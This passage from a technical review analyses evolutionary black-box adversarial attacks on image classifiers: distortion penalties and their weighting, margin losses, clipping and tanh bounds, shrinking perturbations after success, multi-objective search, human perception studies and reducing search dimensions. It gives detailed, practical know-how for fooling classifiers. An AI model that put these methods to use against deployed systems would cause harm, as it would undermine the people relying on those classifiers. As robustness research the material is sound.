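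Sometimes no value of β picks the best candidate. Suppose a fifth candidate, E, has an L2 norm of 1.1 and probabilities of 0.30 for "9" and 0.28 for "4", with the rest spread over the other eight digits. E is the closest adversarial image of the five. But its loss is 1.20, and for every β at least one of B, C and D has a lower F. On a plot of loss against distance, E lies above the straight line from B to C, and a weighted sum can select only points on the lower edge of the candidates' convex hull. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to avoid weighted sums and limit the distortion instead. A simpler precaution is to record the closest successful image that the search has queried, whatever its F.

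### The unit of distortion

The effect of β depends on how D is measured. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.46 on a 784-pixel image, about the size that Luo and colleagues found with CMA-ES, has a mean squared pixel error of 1.46² / 784, or 0.0027. With β = 1, the penalty is therefore 1.46 if D is the L2 norm and 0.0027 if D is the mean squared error. The table shows which β would give this perturbation the same penalty under each measure.

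| Unit of D | Value for this perturbation | β that gives a penalty of 1.46 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 1.46 | 1 |
| Squared L2 norm | 2.13 | 0.68 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.052 | 28 |
| Mean squared error, pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.0027 | 537 |
| Mean squared error, pixels from 0 to 255 | 177 | 0.008 |

These values of β are equivalent only at this one distance. If the distance doubles, a penalty on the L2 norm doubles, but one on the squared norm or the mean squared error quadruples. Even near the original picture, the L2 penalty rises by β per unit of distance, so a small change lowers F only if the loss falls faster than that. A squared penalty barely rises at first, so if the loss has any slope there, some small change will lower F.

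Image size also matters, because the L2 norm grows with the number of pixels and the mean squared error does not. If an attacker moves from digits to 299 × 299 colour photographs and keeps β = 1 on the L2 norm, the penalty becomes about 18 times larger for the same change per pixel.

### A flat loss near the original

When the classifier is confident, the untargeted objective barely registers progress toward an adversarial image. Cutting the correct label's probability from 0.9999 to 0.99 multiplies the combined probability of the other labels by a hundred, but lowers ln p_correct by only 0.01. If the change to the image has an L2 norm of 0.5, any β above 0.02 gives the unchanged image a better score.

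Carlini and Wagner provide a way to see how far this flat region extends. They moved in a straight line from originals to adversarial images and found that the target's logit, the raw score behind its probability, changed almost linearly. Suppose, then, that the log-odds of the correct label, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall steadily from 9.21 at the original (p = 0.9999) to zero at an L2 distance of 1.5. That is a fall of 6.14 per unit of distance. With β = 1 on the L2 norm, F changes as follows:

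| L2 distance | P(correct label) | ln P | F at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| 0.75 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| 1.14 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 1.04 |
| 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.81 |
| 1.86 | 0.10 | −2.30 | −0.44 |
| 2.25 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.36 |

Moving halfway to the boundary lowers the first term by only 0.01. F rises until well past the halfway point, so a search that starts at the original image faces a hill, with better values on the far side.

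CMA-ES is especially vulnerable to this because it uses only the candidates' ranks. Without a penalty, the flatness would hardly matter, because a loss difference of 0.00003 ranks two candidates as well as a difference of 3, provided the classifier returns enough decimal places. With β = 1 and σ = 0.05, the first samples in this example have a standard deviation of about 0.00003 in loss and about 0.035 in L2 norm. The penalty therefore determines nearly all of the ranking, and CMA-ES selects samples that happen to have a small norm.

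The targeted objective does not have this problem. When the target's log-odds rise steadily, the slope of its loss is proportional to 1 − p_target, which is largest at the start, when the target is improbable. An attacker who accepts any wrong label can therefore do better by targeting the second most probable class.

This seems to conflict with Carlini and Wagner, who compared seven losses in targeted attacks and called cross-entropy the worst. They explain that its gradient averaged 2⁻²⁰ near the original and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial image, so a constant large enough to start the search is about a million times too large later. One would expect such a small initial gradient from the target's probability, which barely changes while it is close to zero, but not from its logarithm. Their results also suggest that the problem is using the probability itself. For randomly chosen targets,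 the three losses built directly on probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of digits in the main version of the attack. Cross-entropy succeeded on all of them, with a mean L2 norm of 4.35. Another loss based on the logarithm of the target's probability averaged 3.58, close to the 3.47 of the loss they preferred.

### Confidence after the label has flipped

The table above also shows the opposite failure, in which F keeps falling after the label flips at a distance of 1.5. It falls by almost 2 between 1.86 and 2.25 alone. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so each tenfold cut in the correct label's probability lowers F by another 2.30. On this line, no β puts the minimum at the boundary if the penalty uses the L2 norm. When β is below 6.14, F eventually falls steadily until the pixels reach black or white, and when β is above 6.14, the unchanged image has the lowest F.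 A penalty on the squared norm creates a minimum, but only at a distance of about 3 or more, twice what the attack needs. Any β large enough to bring that minimum closer also makes F higher there than at the unchanged image.

The targeted loss cannot fall below zero, so once the target has half of the probability, the loss can fall by at most 0.69. That can still offset the penalty on a large distortion when β is small or D is measured in a unit that gives small values. With β = 1 on the mean squared error, raising the target's probability from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.04, enough to offset the penalty on a mean squared error of 0.04, about 15 times that of the digit perturbation in the unit table.

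Carlini and Wagner avoid the problem with a margin loss:

f = max(Z_rival − Z_target, −κ)

Z_target is the target's logit and Z_rival is the highest logit among the other labels. With κ = 0, f falls to its minimum of zero once the target takes the lead, and after that only a smaller distortion improves F. With a positive κ, f keeps falling until the target leads by κ. For an untargeted attack, the margin is the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit. An attacker who sees only probabilities can still compute the margin, because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities.

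In the digit example, the margin loss is 3.88 for A, 1.32 for B and zero for C, D and E. With this loss, any β between zero and 3.5 selects E, the closest adversarial image, which cross-entropy could not select with any β. On the straight line of the last example, any β below 6.14 puts the minimum exactly at the boundary. The attacker still has to choose β, but the margin loss makes the result much less sensitive to its exact value.

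The other response is to change the penalty during the search. An attacker can start with β at zero, which also gets the search off the flat region, and raise it after the first success. Some published schedules tighten a limit instead. Carlini and Wagner found that a plain L∞ penalty, which measures distortion by the largest pixel change, makes gradient descent oscillate because it reduces only that change while others almost as large can grow. They replaced it with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% whenever all changes are below it.

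Wang and colleagues use a similar rule in a genetic algorithm that evolves a single perturbation for many photographs. In the notation used here, they minimise

F(δ) = −(misclassification score) + β · max(0, ‖δ‖ − limit)

They keep β fixed and lower the limit exponentially from 85 to 35, reaching about 55 halfway through the run. These limits apply to the rescaled pixel values that their networks take as input. In their illustrated run of 64 generations, the score rose from 0.516 to 0.547 while the noise became visibly weaker. The final perturbation cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 31%. Because F changes every generation, they also stopped carrying the best candidate over automatically, so an old solution is kept only if it still scores well enough under the new limit. CMA-ES compares only candidates from the same generation, so its rankings stay consistent when the penalty changes between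 generations. A (1+1)-ES has to recompute its parent's F after each change, but this takes no new query.

*EvoGrad* (Kfir, Sarafian and colleagues, 2025) gradually shifts the emphasis from raising the classifier's loss to reducing pixel error. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, compares the cross-entropy with the level needed for misclassification. Below that level, the formula strongly favours more loss. Above it, further loss counts only logarithmically, and reducing pixel error is meant to matter more. As printed, however, the formula favours larger pixel errors above the threshold, presumably because of a sign error. Even with this schedule, CMA-ES alone ended at a mean squared error of 0.05, while the methods that learned an approximate gradient reached 0.001 to 0.002.

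### The 2019 test with CMA-ES

Luo and colleagues tested the penalty with CMA-ES in 2019. They attacked LeNet, a small network that classified 98.9% of MNIST test digits correctly, and a version of ResNet-18 with 90.1% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The target was always the class that the classifier ranked second for the original image. The mean started at zero with σ = 0.05, half of each population counted as elite, and β was 1. The search stopped as soon as the best candidate received the target label. The success rate was therefore 100% by design, so they compared only the size of the changes.

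The first comparison on MNIST used four algorithms without a penalty: a simple genetic algorithm, the parameter-exploring policy gradient (PEPG), the OpenAI evolution strategy and CMA-ES. PEPG and the OpenAI strategy both estimate how to shift a sampling distribution, much as natural evolution strategies do. The table gives L2 norms, with the structural similarity index (SSIM) in brackets. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.

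| Algorithm | Population 25 | Population 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 1.953 (0.804) | 1.793 (0.815) |
| PEPG | 2.124 (0.791) | 1.769 (0.816) |
| OpenAI evolution strategy | 1.947 (0.803) | 1.657 (0.825) |
| CMA-ES | 1.465 (0.847) | 1.828 (0.812) |

Luo and colleagues conclude that CMA-ES performs best. It leads clearly with a population of 25, but with a population of 100 it has the largest L2 norm and the lowest similarity of the four methods. Luo and colleagues also give no query counts, and stopping at the first success favours whichever method crosses the boundary with the least noise in its samples.

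They then ran CMA-ES with a penalty on either the L2 or the L∞ norm. Each cell below gives the resulting L2 norm, followed by the L∞ norm.

| Images and population | No penalty | L2 penalty | L∞ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 25 | 1.465 / 0.256 | 1.406 / 0.249 | 1.461 / 0.216 |
| MNIST, 100 | 1.828 / 0.302 | 1.780 / 0.296 | 1.477 / 0.232 |
| CIFAR-10, 25 | 3.430 / 0.233 | 3.415 / 0.231 | 3.423 / 0.230 |
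| CIFAR-10, 100 | 2.831 / 0.193 | 2.818 / 0.191 | 2.831 / 0.188 |

On MNIST, the L2 penalty reduced the L2 norm by 4% with 25 candidates and by 3% with 100. On CIFAR-10, the reduction was less than 0.5%. Only the L∞ penalty on MNIST with 100 candidates had a large effect, cutting the L2 norm by 19% and the largest pixel change by 23%. Luo and colleagues suggest that L∞ may be the better choice for large populations, but say they are not very confident. Their caution is justified, because they report neither the number of images nor the spread of the results. The pseudocode also omits the penalty from the line that computes fitness, although the differences in the table suggest that the program included it.

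The set-up may explain why the penalty has so little effect. The loop ends at the first success, so the search never goes on to reduce the distortion of an image that is already misclassified. The penalty can only influence the route to the decision boundary, and its influence there is weak. Samples from one generation differ by only about 0.035 in L2 norm, so at β = 1 the penalty shifts their scores by about that much. If the target's log-odds changed by 6 per unit of distance, as in the invented example, the loss would vary by about 0.3 and largely determine how the samples rank.

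Much of the remaining distortion may be the random spread calculated in the previous section for σ = 0.05, about 1.40 on a digit and 2.77 on a small photograph. All the L2 norms in the penalty table are above those values, several only slightly. This is still an inference, and the evidence is stronger for photographs than for digits. When Carlini and Wagner used gradients and took the easiest wrong label for each image, they needed an average L2 norm of only 0.17 on CIFAR-10 but 1.36 on MNIST. Their networks were different, but that probably does not explain such a large gap on photographs. On digits, 1.41 may be close to what the attack requires. Repeating the experiment with σ = 0.01 would help to settle the question, because samples would then lie only 0.28 from the mean on digits and 0.55 on photographs.

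The 19% reduction doesn't fit this account well. In the first generation, the largest pixel change varies only about half as much between samples as the L2 norm does, so at the same β the L∞ penalty should have had less influence on the ranking. The reduction could come from a real interaction with population size, or from chance in a small set of images.

### A penalty inside a fixed limit

QuEry Attack, an untargeted genetic algorithm, combines a penalty with a hard limit. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, minimise

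F(δ) = Z_correct − Z_rival + β · ‖δ‖₂, with no pixel change larger than ε

where Z_rival is the highest logit among the wrong labels and β = 1. They added the penalty because most of the adversarial images they evolved lay at the edge of the permitted region, and they wanted to give precedence to closer ones. The first term is a margin without a floor, so in principle it could go on falling after the label flips. In practice it cannot, because the attack stops at the first success.

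Each run starts with 70 candidates made by adding vertical stripes of strength ε. A mutation then adds plus or minus 2ε to a square patch and clips the result to the limit, which leaves almost every value in the patch at plus or minus ε. Crossover only exchanges values between candidates. The penalty can therefore favour candidates with more untouched pixels, but the attack can rarely make a change smaller than ε. The hard limit also caps the penalty. With ε = 6/255, the L2 norm cannot exceed 1.3 on a CIFAR-10 image or 9.1 on a 224 × 224 colour photograph, so for the same β the maximum penalty is seven times as large on the photograph.

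On ImageNet photographs, QuEry Attack succeeded on at least 99.5% of 200 images for each of three networks. At ε = 24/255 the median number of queries was one, so at least half of the runs succeeded with their first candidate, before the penalty was used to rank any candidates. At 6/255 the medians were 77 to 276 queries, enough for only a few generations. Lapid and colleagues credit the striped starting images with much of the speed. They did not run the attack without the penalty, and the results don't show that the penalty made the changes smaller.

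### A wider test of the weight

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) ran the broadest recent test of β in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. Their untargeted attacks used cross-entropy, an L2 penalty and a hard limit ε on each pixel change. They compared seven optimisers, including a genetic algorithm and four kinds of differential evolution, but not CMA-ES. Each run allowed 500 candidates and 500 iterations. The table covers three of these optimisers on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1. SHADE is a form of differential evolution that tunes its own settings. Each cell gives the success rate and the root mean squared pixel error of the successful images.

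| β | Genetic algorithm | Differential evolution | SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 0.057 | 29% / 0.071 | 26% / 0.062 |
| 0.1 | 61% / 0.057 | 60% / 0.074 | 40% / 0.061 |
| 1 | 82% / 0.057 | 49% / 0.075 | 57% / 0.050 |
| 10 | 52% / 0.054 | 49% / 0.069 | 39% / 0.043 |
| 100 | 34% / 0.051 | 48% / 0.068 | 38% / 0.044 |

Increasing β a thousandfold, from 0.1 to 100, reduced the error by about a tenth for the genetic algorithm and differential evolution, and by about a quarter for SHADE. Doubling ε to 0.2 roughly doubled the error for all three. Zarzecki and Arabas therefore call ε the most decisive factor for success. These averages cover only successful attacks, so each row is based on a somewhat different set of images.

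The starting population seems to explain much of the distortion. If the first perturbations are spread evenly between −ε and ε, their root mean squared error is ε/√3, or 0.058 for ε = 0.1. The genetic algorithm's successful images had errors of 0.057 for every β up to 1. The CMA-ES results may show the same pattern, although their initial noise came from a different source.

The rise in success with a light penalty is harder to interpret. Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that the penalty pulls the population towards perturbations that cross the boundary with less distortion. But pixel error gives no information about the classifier, so a search that ranks by loss alone should be at least as good at changing labels. In their runs without a penalty, nearly every optimiser that succeeded has a "first success" value of exactly 1, so all of those successes apparently came at the very start of the search.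 This suggests a problem with the unpenalised runs, perhaps in how they stopped or how the program counted successes, and makes them a poor baseline for judging the penalty. The success rates also differ by multiples of 1.3 percentage points, which suggests that the experiment used only 77 images.

Zarzecki and Arabas print the penalty as a squared L2 norm, but their objective values fit the plain norm. With β = 100 and ε = 0.01, the genetic algorithm's successful changes had an L2 norm of about 0.29, and the average objective, which they maximise, was −28.85. The plain norm gives a penalty of about 29, while the squared norm would give about 8. Someone who copied both β = 1 and the printed formula would apply about three times the intended penalty to a typical change at ε = 0.1.

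## Other ways to keep the change small

A distortion penalty discourages large changes but doesn't rule them out, and the attacker has to guess its weight β. Instead, an attacker can set a limit in advance on how much each pixel can change, shrink the perturbation once it works, or keep a range of compromises between a small change and a successful attack and choose among them at the end.

### Clipping to a limit

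The simplest limit is an L∞ bound, under which no pixel value may change by more than ε. The search draws a perturbation as usual. Before querying the model, the program sets any change above ε to ε and any change below −ε to −ε, so every queried image stays within the limit.

Many changes end up exactly on the boundary. When σ equals ε and the mean is zero, 32% of the drawn changes fall outside the limit, or about 249 of the 784 pixels in each sample. When σ is twice ε, the share is 62%. Redrawing a sample until it fits would almost never work at these settings, since even with σ = ε the chance that all 784 changes fall inside the limit is about 1 in 10¹³⁰. Redrawing becomes practical only when σ is about a quarter of ε, where 95% of samples fit.

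Boundary values often work well for the attack. Meunier and colleagues cite a finding that projected gradient descent mostly ends at the corners of the permitted region, where every change is either +ε or −ε. Clipping causes difficulty, however, when CMA-ES uses the clipped samples to update its search distribution.

If the program passes the clipped values to the updates, CMA-ES narrows its distribution for a reason unrelated to the classifier. With σ = ε, for example, clipping reduces the standard deviation of each pixel's change to 72% of its original value. If the program passes the raw values instead, the mean can drift far outside the limit. With ε = 0.05, raw changes of 0.06 and 0.20 are both clipped to 0.05, so they give the same image and the same F, and nothing pulls the mean back. If the mean for a pixel reaches 0.20 while σ is 0.05, almost every sample gives that pixel the same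 clipped change, so the search rarely tests any other value for it.

Penalizing the amount clipped, as described earlier for pixels beyond black or white, works here too. This again requires choosing a weight, but it probably needs less careful tuning than β, because the penalty only has to keep the raw values near the limit.

### The tanh substitution

Meunier and colleagues avoid clipping to ε with a substitution borrowed from Carlini and Wagner:

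δ = ε · tanh(τ)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. CMA-ES can therefore search over all values of τ, and the resulting change is always permitted.

The table shows the results of both methods for five raw values, using a pixel with brightness 0.40 and a limit of ε = 0.05. Setting τ to the raw value divided by ε makes the two methods agree for small changes.

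| Raw change drawn | δ after clipping | τ | δ = 0.05 · tanh(τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.2 | 0.0099 |
| 0.04 | 0.0400 | 0.8 | 0.0332 |
| 0.06 | 0.0500 | 1.2 | 0.0417 |
| 0.10 | 0.0500 | 2.0 | 0.0482 |
| 0.20 | 0.0500 | 4.0 | 0.04997 |

Neither method lets the pixel go above 0.45. Clipping makes the last three rows identical, while the substitution keeps them distinct, so CMA-ES can still rank them. But the differences soon become tiny as τ grows. In an image file with 256 brightness levels, every τ above about 2 gives a change within half a level of the limit.

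Suppose that brightening this pixel always lowers the loss. With clipping, F reaches its minimum at a raw change of 0.05, but with the substitution it keeps falling by ever smaller amounts as τ grows, so no finite τ is best. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of candidates, so even a negligible gain can move the mean towards larger τ.

Meunier and colleagues conclude that this favours algorithms that can enlarge their steps quickly. They point to the step-size rule of CMA-ES and to a (1+1)-ES that draws its steps from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large steps. On whole images, though, CMA-ES does not enlarge its steps especially quickly. At the 1.1% growth per generation calculated earlier for a 784-pixel digit, σ takes about 63 generations, or 1,450 queries, to double.

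The substitution also makes the same step in τ change some pixels more than others. Raising τ by 0.2 changes a pixel by 0.0099 when τ starts at 0, but by only 0.0006 when it starts at 2. A pixel that moved towards the wrong end of its range early in the search is therefore slow to return. Learning a separate scale for each pixel, as CMA-ES does when it keeps only the diagonal of C, should help.

An attack that stops at its first success never has to reach the infinite optimum. Adding a distortion penalty also reduces the problem, because it gives a finite best τ to any pixel whose best change lies strictly inside the limit. The formula enforces only ε, so a pixel with brightness 0.02 still needs a second limit, because subtracting 0.05 would make it darker than black.

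### Shrinking after success

An attacker can also ignore distortion at first, find any misclassified image, and then reduce the change. If the program accepts a reduction only when the label stays wrong, the result is never worse than the first success. The method needs only label access and has no β to set, but it uses extra queries.

The quickest version scales down the whole perturbation δ. The program queries x + tδ, where x is the original image and t is between 0 and 1, and repeatedly halves the interval in which the label flips. Ten queries locate the flip to within a thousandth of the length of δ. This helps when the search has gone far past the boundary, but achieves little if the search stopped at its first success, because that image is probably only just past the boundary.

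Scaling down the whole change shrinks its useful parts and its random noise equally, and noise makes up most of the length of a CMA-ES sample. Undoing changes pixel by pixel can remove noise while keeping the useful changes. If the classifier were linear near the image, about half of the random changes would work against misclassification. Undoing those would cut a typical L2 norm of 1.40 to about 0.99 and make the image more firmly misclassified. One pass over a handwritten digit takes 784 queries, one per pixel.

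Salamati and colleagues' program halves the largest pixel change and checks the label. If the image is still misclassified, the program moves on to whichever change is now the largest. Otherwise it partly restores the change and continues with the same pixel. They tested this on handwritten digits after three generations of CMA-ES with 240 candidates each, using the L∞ norm as the distortion measure. Averaged over the ten digits, the largest pixel change fell from 58% of the full brightness range to 22%, which is still easy to see. The procedure can be slow. In a normally distributed perturbation of 784 pixels, about 70 changes are more than half as large as the largest, so halving the L∞ norm takes at least that many successful queries.

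CMA-ES can also reduce the distortion itself. Salamati and colleagues rank every misclassified candidate above every correctly classified one, and rank by distortion within each group. Once some candidates are misclassified, the search moves towards those closest to the original. Until then, the candidates closest to the original rank highest, so the initial σ has to be large enough for a candidate to be misclassified by chance.

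*A CMA-ES-based adversarial attack on black-box deep neural networks* (2019) describes an early attack on ImageNet classifiers that used a CMA-based "perturbation compression" step to reduce the perturbation more smoothly. The attack had a higher success rate than the best black-box attack of the time and used 30% fewer queries. It also had a method for avoiding uninformative queries, so these gains do not measure the effect of the compression step alone.

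### Keeping a set of trade-offs

Multi-objective search treats classifier loss and distortion as two separate numbers and never adds them. It compares candidates by Pareto dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is better on at least one objective and no worse on the other. Candidates B and E from the previous section, together with a new candidate G, give an example:

| Candidate | L2 norm | Loss for "9" |
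|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8 | 1.61 |
| E | 1.1 | 1.20 |
| G | 1.3 | 1.50 |

E dominates G because it is closer to the original and has a lower loss. Neither B nor E dominates the other, since B is closer and E has the lower loss. B and E form the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. A multi-objective search therefore keeps E, which no weighted sum of distance and cross-entropy could select.

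However, the search spreads its queries over the whole front, including parts that are no use to the attacker. The unchanged picture, for example, is always on the front, because no candidate has less distortion. The method also fits ordinary CMA-ES poorly, because CMA-ES moves a single mean, and the average of a faint change that fails and a strong one that succeeds may not be a good compromise.

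*Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2024) compared one single-objective and four multi-objective algorithms, all built on differential evolution. The first objective was the gap between the two highest class probabilities until the label flipped, and minus the probability of the wrong label after that. The multi-objective algorithms also used a second objective, the number of changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changed. Each candidate was a short list of pixels with new colours, and mutations added, deleted or altered entries.

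The experiments used 150 ImageNet photographs from different classes, all of which the network VGG-19 had labelled correctly with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. They covered five networks and repeated every attack ten times, with 37,500 runs in total. Each run had 20 candidates and at most 600 generations, and continued for 20 generations after the first success to look for a smaller change.

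The single-objective search was the fastest and succeeded significantly more often than the other four. NSGA-II, a multi-objective algorithm, changed the fewest pixels. It ranks candidates on the Pareto front first, then those that would be on the front if the first group were removed, and so on. Within each group, it ranks candidates with few close neighbours higher.

The single-objective search changed fewer pixels than three of the four multi-objective algorithms, although its objective did not include that number. The encoding probably explains much of this, since every search began with short lists and could delete entries. MOEA/D changed the most pixels, even though it splits the problem into many weighted sums with different weights, which amounts to trying many values of β side by side.

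The group's earlier comparison, *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2023), shows more clearly how much extra computation the multi-objective search needs. In attacks on the network VGG-16 with 50 photographs, it changed 54 pixels on average, compared with 67 for the single-objective search. But the multi-objective search needed 90 generations instead of 32, or about 1,800 queries instead of 640, and took 547 seconds instead of 176.

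In the 2024 study, Bartlett and colleagues also reduced the changes in the successful images. Their program picks a changed pixel at random and moves its colour back towards the original in steps of 20%. If the correct label returns, the program undoes the last step and picks another pixel. It stops when too many attempts have failed. The table gives the results for three of the algorithms on a photograph of a Welsh springer spaniel.

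| Search | Changed pixels, before and after | Total colour difference, before and after | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-objective | 28 → 3 | 7,438 → 1,086 | 85 |
| NSGA-II | 16 → 2 | 4,719 → 549 | 47 |
| MOEA/D | 6,098 → 3 | 1,550,187 → 415 | 7,739 |

The paper's text gives a colour reduction of about 43% for this photograph, but its figures give 88% for NSGA-II and more for MOEA/D. After shrinking, the three results are almost equally sparse, and the search that started with by far the largest change ended with the smallest colour difference. For this photograph, the choice of search mainly affected how much shrinking was left for the second stage. An attacker might therefore do better with a fast single-objective search followed by shrinking than with a multi-objective search, although one photograph is weak evidence.

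A hard limit may also be the better choice when the only goal is to fool the classifier. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier genetic algorithm, EUPA, that evolved one perturbation for many images. One version kept the noise below a threshold, and the other searched for a Pareto front of noise and attack strength. EUPA's developers rated the threshold version the better attack.

### What people notice

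All of these methods need a numerical measure of distortion, and that measure may have little to do with what people see. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue that closeness in a pixel norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

Two simple changes to a handwritten digit show that a smaller L2 norm doesn't always mean a less noticeable change. Moving a white stroke 20 pixels tall and two pixels wide by one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels completely, for an L2 norm of 6.3, yet a reader would hardly notice. Turning six black pixels white has an L2 norm of only 2.4, but it can close the open top of a "4" so that it looks like a "9", which would then be the correct label.

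*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) used a behavioural experiment to compare several measures of image change, including pixel norms, structural similarity and distances between a network's internal representations of the two images, with the point at which people just notice a difference. The pixel 3-norm came closest to human judgement but still left considerable variation unexplained. This norm is the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute pixel changes, so it gives large changes more weight than the L2 norm does.

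Salamati and colleagues tested whether people agree on which altered images look closest to an original. Twenty students and researchers, aged 22 to 36, looked at ten original images of traffic signs and everyday objects. They saw up to 20 misclassified versions of each original and picked the five that looked closest to it. On average, a participant's selection differed from the group's average selection by 0.73 choices. A selection based on the L1 norm, the sum of all absolute pixel changes, differed by 1.18.

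Salamati and colleagues take this as evidence that people agree with one another and judge differently from the L1 norm. The strength of that agreement depends on how many versions were on the screen. Random picks from 20 would have given a difference of 3.75, but picks from six only 0.83. The L1 norm also did fairly well, since it was less than half a choice further from the group's average than a typical participant was.

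Salamati and colleagues then put a person inside the CMA-ES loop to choose the parents of each generation. With four candidates per generation and two parents, a full run required 180 decisions, and a shorter version required 100. They found the resulting traffic signs better-looking than those made using the L1 norm, but describe this as a subjective impression. A stronger test would be to have other people compare the two sets without knowing which was which.

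Salamati and colleagues had noticed that an average change of only 4% per pixel value made a stop sign look fuzzy. So they also used CMA-ES to search for just three numbers, which darken the red, green and blue in the whole picture. On small colour photographs, this fooled the network every time with an average change of 17%, compared with 1% when the search changed individual pixels. The darkened pictures are much worse by the L1 norm, though they contain no noise. With so few variables, three rounds of human choices were enough, and the researchers again thought the resulting colours were closer to the original than those selected using the norm.

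Their last experiment used digit classifiers trained to keep the same label within a given L∞ distance of each training image. The fast gradient sign method, limited to that distance, succeeded on 0% to 37% of images, and CMA-ES with human judgement succeeded on 47% to 83%. CMA-ES had no L∞ limit, and its successes included any misclassified image that people could still read correctly, so the higher rates don't show that it is the stronger attack. They do show that networks trained to resist small pixel changes could still be fooled by larger changes that left the digit readable to people.

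It is much easier to keep an image recognisable than to hide that it has been altered. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) points out that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against robust networks. Bradley and Blossom (2023) surveyed people and found that images from a genetic algorithm looked more like the originals than images from existing methods did. The survey compared attacks with each other, so the better images may still be visibly altered.

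Fazlija (2025) describes SCOOTER, a framework for testing whether people can see the alteration. It sets out how many participants such a study needs, since a small study can easily miss a difference that exists, and how close the average ratings of real and altered images must be to count as equivalent. In a study with 346 participants, none of the six attacks tested produced imperceptible images. Three of the attacks altered colours, and the other three used diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise.

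## Reducing the number of variables to search

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values. A full covariance matrix C over that many variables has 22.7 billion entries and takes about 91 GB at four bytes each, more than the 80 GB of memory on the graphics processor that Duwe and colleagues used for their attacks. The matrix for a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, takes only about 38 MB.

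Computing time grows too. Ros and Hansen (2008), in *A Simple Modification in CMA-ES Achieving Linear Time and Space Complexity*, report that drawing one candidate from a full C takes about n² operations. A program must also factorise C before sampling from an updated matrix. This takes about n³ operations, so programs usually do it only once every n/10 generations, which is every 15,000 generations for the large photograph. With the default population of 39, an attack limited to 10,000 queries ends after 256 generations, so it would store a 91 GB matrix but draw every candidate from the initial spherical distribution. *LM-CMA* (2015) puts the practical limit for a full matrix at about 10,000 variables.

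### Keeping only the diagonal

Ros and Hansen's remedy, called sep-CMA-ES or diagonal CMA-ES, sets every off-diagonal entry of C to zero and updates only the diagonal. For variable j, the rule is the ordinary update restricted to one entry:

C_jj ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ) C_jj + c₁ (p_c)_j² + c_μ (w₁ (y₍₁₎)_j² + … + w_μ (y₍μ₎)_j²)

The program now stores n numbers instead of n², about 0.6 MB for the large photograph, and factorising C means taking n square roots.

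A diagonal matrix has fewer numbers to estimate, so the learning rate can also be higher. Ros and Hansen multiply it by (n + 2)/3, a factor they chose from tests with 2 to 80 variables. For a 784-pixel digit, the factor is 262. The rank-μ update then needs about 5,500 queries to fill C with mostly recent information, compared with the 1.45 million calculated earlier for the full matrix. For a large photograph with 150,528 variables, it still needs nearly a million queries, so a diagonal matrix solves the storage problem but still requires too many queries.

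The method gives each variable its own scale but does not model how variables interact. It can learn that one pixel can change more than another, but not that two pixels should brighten together. On separable functions of 100 variables, which can be minimised one variable at a time, Ros and Hansen's diagonal version needed about a tenth as many evaluations as full CMA-ES. When they rotated these functions so that the variables interacted, the diagonal version slowed down badly on those that bend much more sharply in some directions than in others, and on one of them it never reached the target.

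Surprisingly, the diagonal version was faster than the full one above 100 variables on the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley in which neighbouring variables depend on each other. Because it learns more quickly, it needed at best about half the evaluations. Ignoring correlations can therefore help when there are too few queries to learn them, as is usual in an image attack.

The diagonal of the covariance matrix C can also help choose which coordinates to search. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) uses a one-parent form of CMA-ES that changes only a few coordinates in each round. The method picks coordinate j with a probability proportional to C_jj, because a large C_jj means that coordinate j changed a lot in earlier successful steps.

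### One change for a whole tile

The attacker can also reduce n itself by dividing the image into square tiles and adding the same change to every pixel in a tile. With tiles 14 pixels wide, the large photograph becomes a grid of 16 × 16 tiles in three colours. This leaves 768 variables, so a full C takes only 2.4 MB.

A grey picture of 4 × 4 pixels shows what this gains and loses. Suppose that the loss for the target label has these slopes, which the search cannot see:

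| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| −2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

If each pixel can change independently by up to 0.05, the best perturbation changes every pixel by the full 0.05 in the direction that lowers the loss. The absolute values of the slopes add up to 30, so the loss falls by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5.

Tiles of 2 × 2 pixels reduce the number of variables from 16 to four. The slopes in the four tiles add up to −8, 8, −4 and 0, so the best tiled perturbation lowers the loss by 0.05 × 20 = 1.0. Tiling loses nothing in the upper two tiles, because the slopes within each tile have the same sign. The lower right tile contributes nothing, because its slopes cancel.

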